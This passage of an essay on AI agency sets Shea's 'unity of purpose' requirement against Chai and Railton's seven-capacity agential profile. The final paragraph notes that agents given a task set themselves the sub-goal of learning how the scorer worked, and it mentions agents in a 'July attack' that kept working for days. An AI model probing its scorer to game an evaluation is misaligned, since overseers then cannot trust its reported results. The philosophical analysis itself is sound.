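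Some accounts hold that an AI system is an agent if it really contains representations of goals and calculates how to achieve them. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that these accounts leave something out, because a system could satisfy them at every moment and still keep undoing its own work. He gives the human example of somebody at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep their friends' respect. Unless they weigh the two in a fairly stable way, they will give up some respect for another plateful and then give up food to win the respect back.

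On the as-if reading, a system has a goal only if describing it as pursuing one helps predict its behaviour. This requires the behaviour to show a consistent pattern, so any system with a goal already has unity of purpose. On the process reading, unity is an extra condition, because a system can compare options without having anything that keeps one comparison consistent with the next. Shea adds that the need for unity grows as a system gets better at pursuing goals, since it then has more ways to undermine its own efforts.

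This is a good amendment to the selection definition, though it doesn't separate people from programs. Shea regards unity as a matter of degree and says that substantial incoherence is normal in people. The gamblers who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot lacked some unity. A program can have unity too. A developer could store the relative importance of speed and appearance in a file that the agent has to consult before every change, and the morning's decision would then agree with the afternoon's. A chess engine that scores every move with the same function has only one purpose, so it has more unity of purpose than any person.

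### Profiles instead of a line

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, don't look for a single line between agents and other things. They list seven capacities, which a system can have to different extents:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours available to it
2. having goals or values and putting its resources into them
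3. using both of these to give each available behaviour an expected value
4. choosing and starting a behaviour on the basis of expected value or some other criterion
5. planning sequences of actions and keeping track of them
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
7. doing all this more or less independently.

The first four nearly match the selection definition, and the other three concern what happens around a choice. Chai and Railton call the combination an agential profile, so two systems can differ in kind without one being more of an agent. A sponge larva can't plan, but it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. They see little reason to deny that the larva is a modest sort of agent, or that a robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room is one.

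A profile suits language-model agents well because it keeps details that a single verdict on whether "language models are agents" would hide. The agent in the grid represented its surroundings vaguely and showed traces of a plan a few moves long. Gemini 1.5 Pro in the block task wrote down the better option but didn't take it, which looks like a weakness in the fourth capacity more than in the first. The agents in the July attack kept working for days. But a profile doesn't show which capacities matter for a given purpose, such as deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised.

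Chai and Railton distinguish current AI agents from people partly by who sets their goals. AI agents get their goals mostly from their users. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination and an engineer gives a coding agent its task, while the system works out the sub-goals and the steps. People and other animals also form and change their final goals. Chai and Railton present this as a current difference, not as a limit on what a program could be.

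Even the freedom to set sub-goals is considerable, and it is hard to take away, because an agent is of little use if its user has to foresee every step. Chai and Railton point out that the same freedom brings the risks. While working on a task they had been given, the agents set themselves the sub-goal of learning how the scorer worked.
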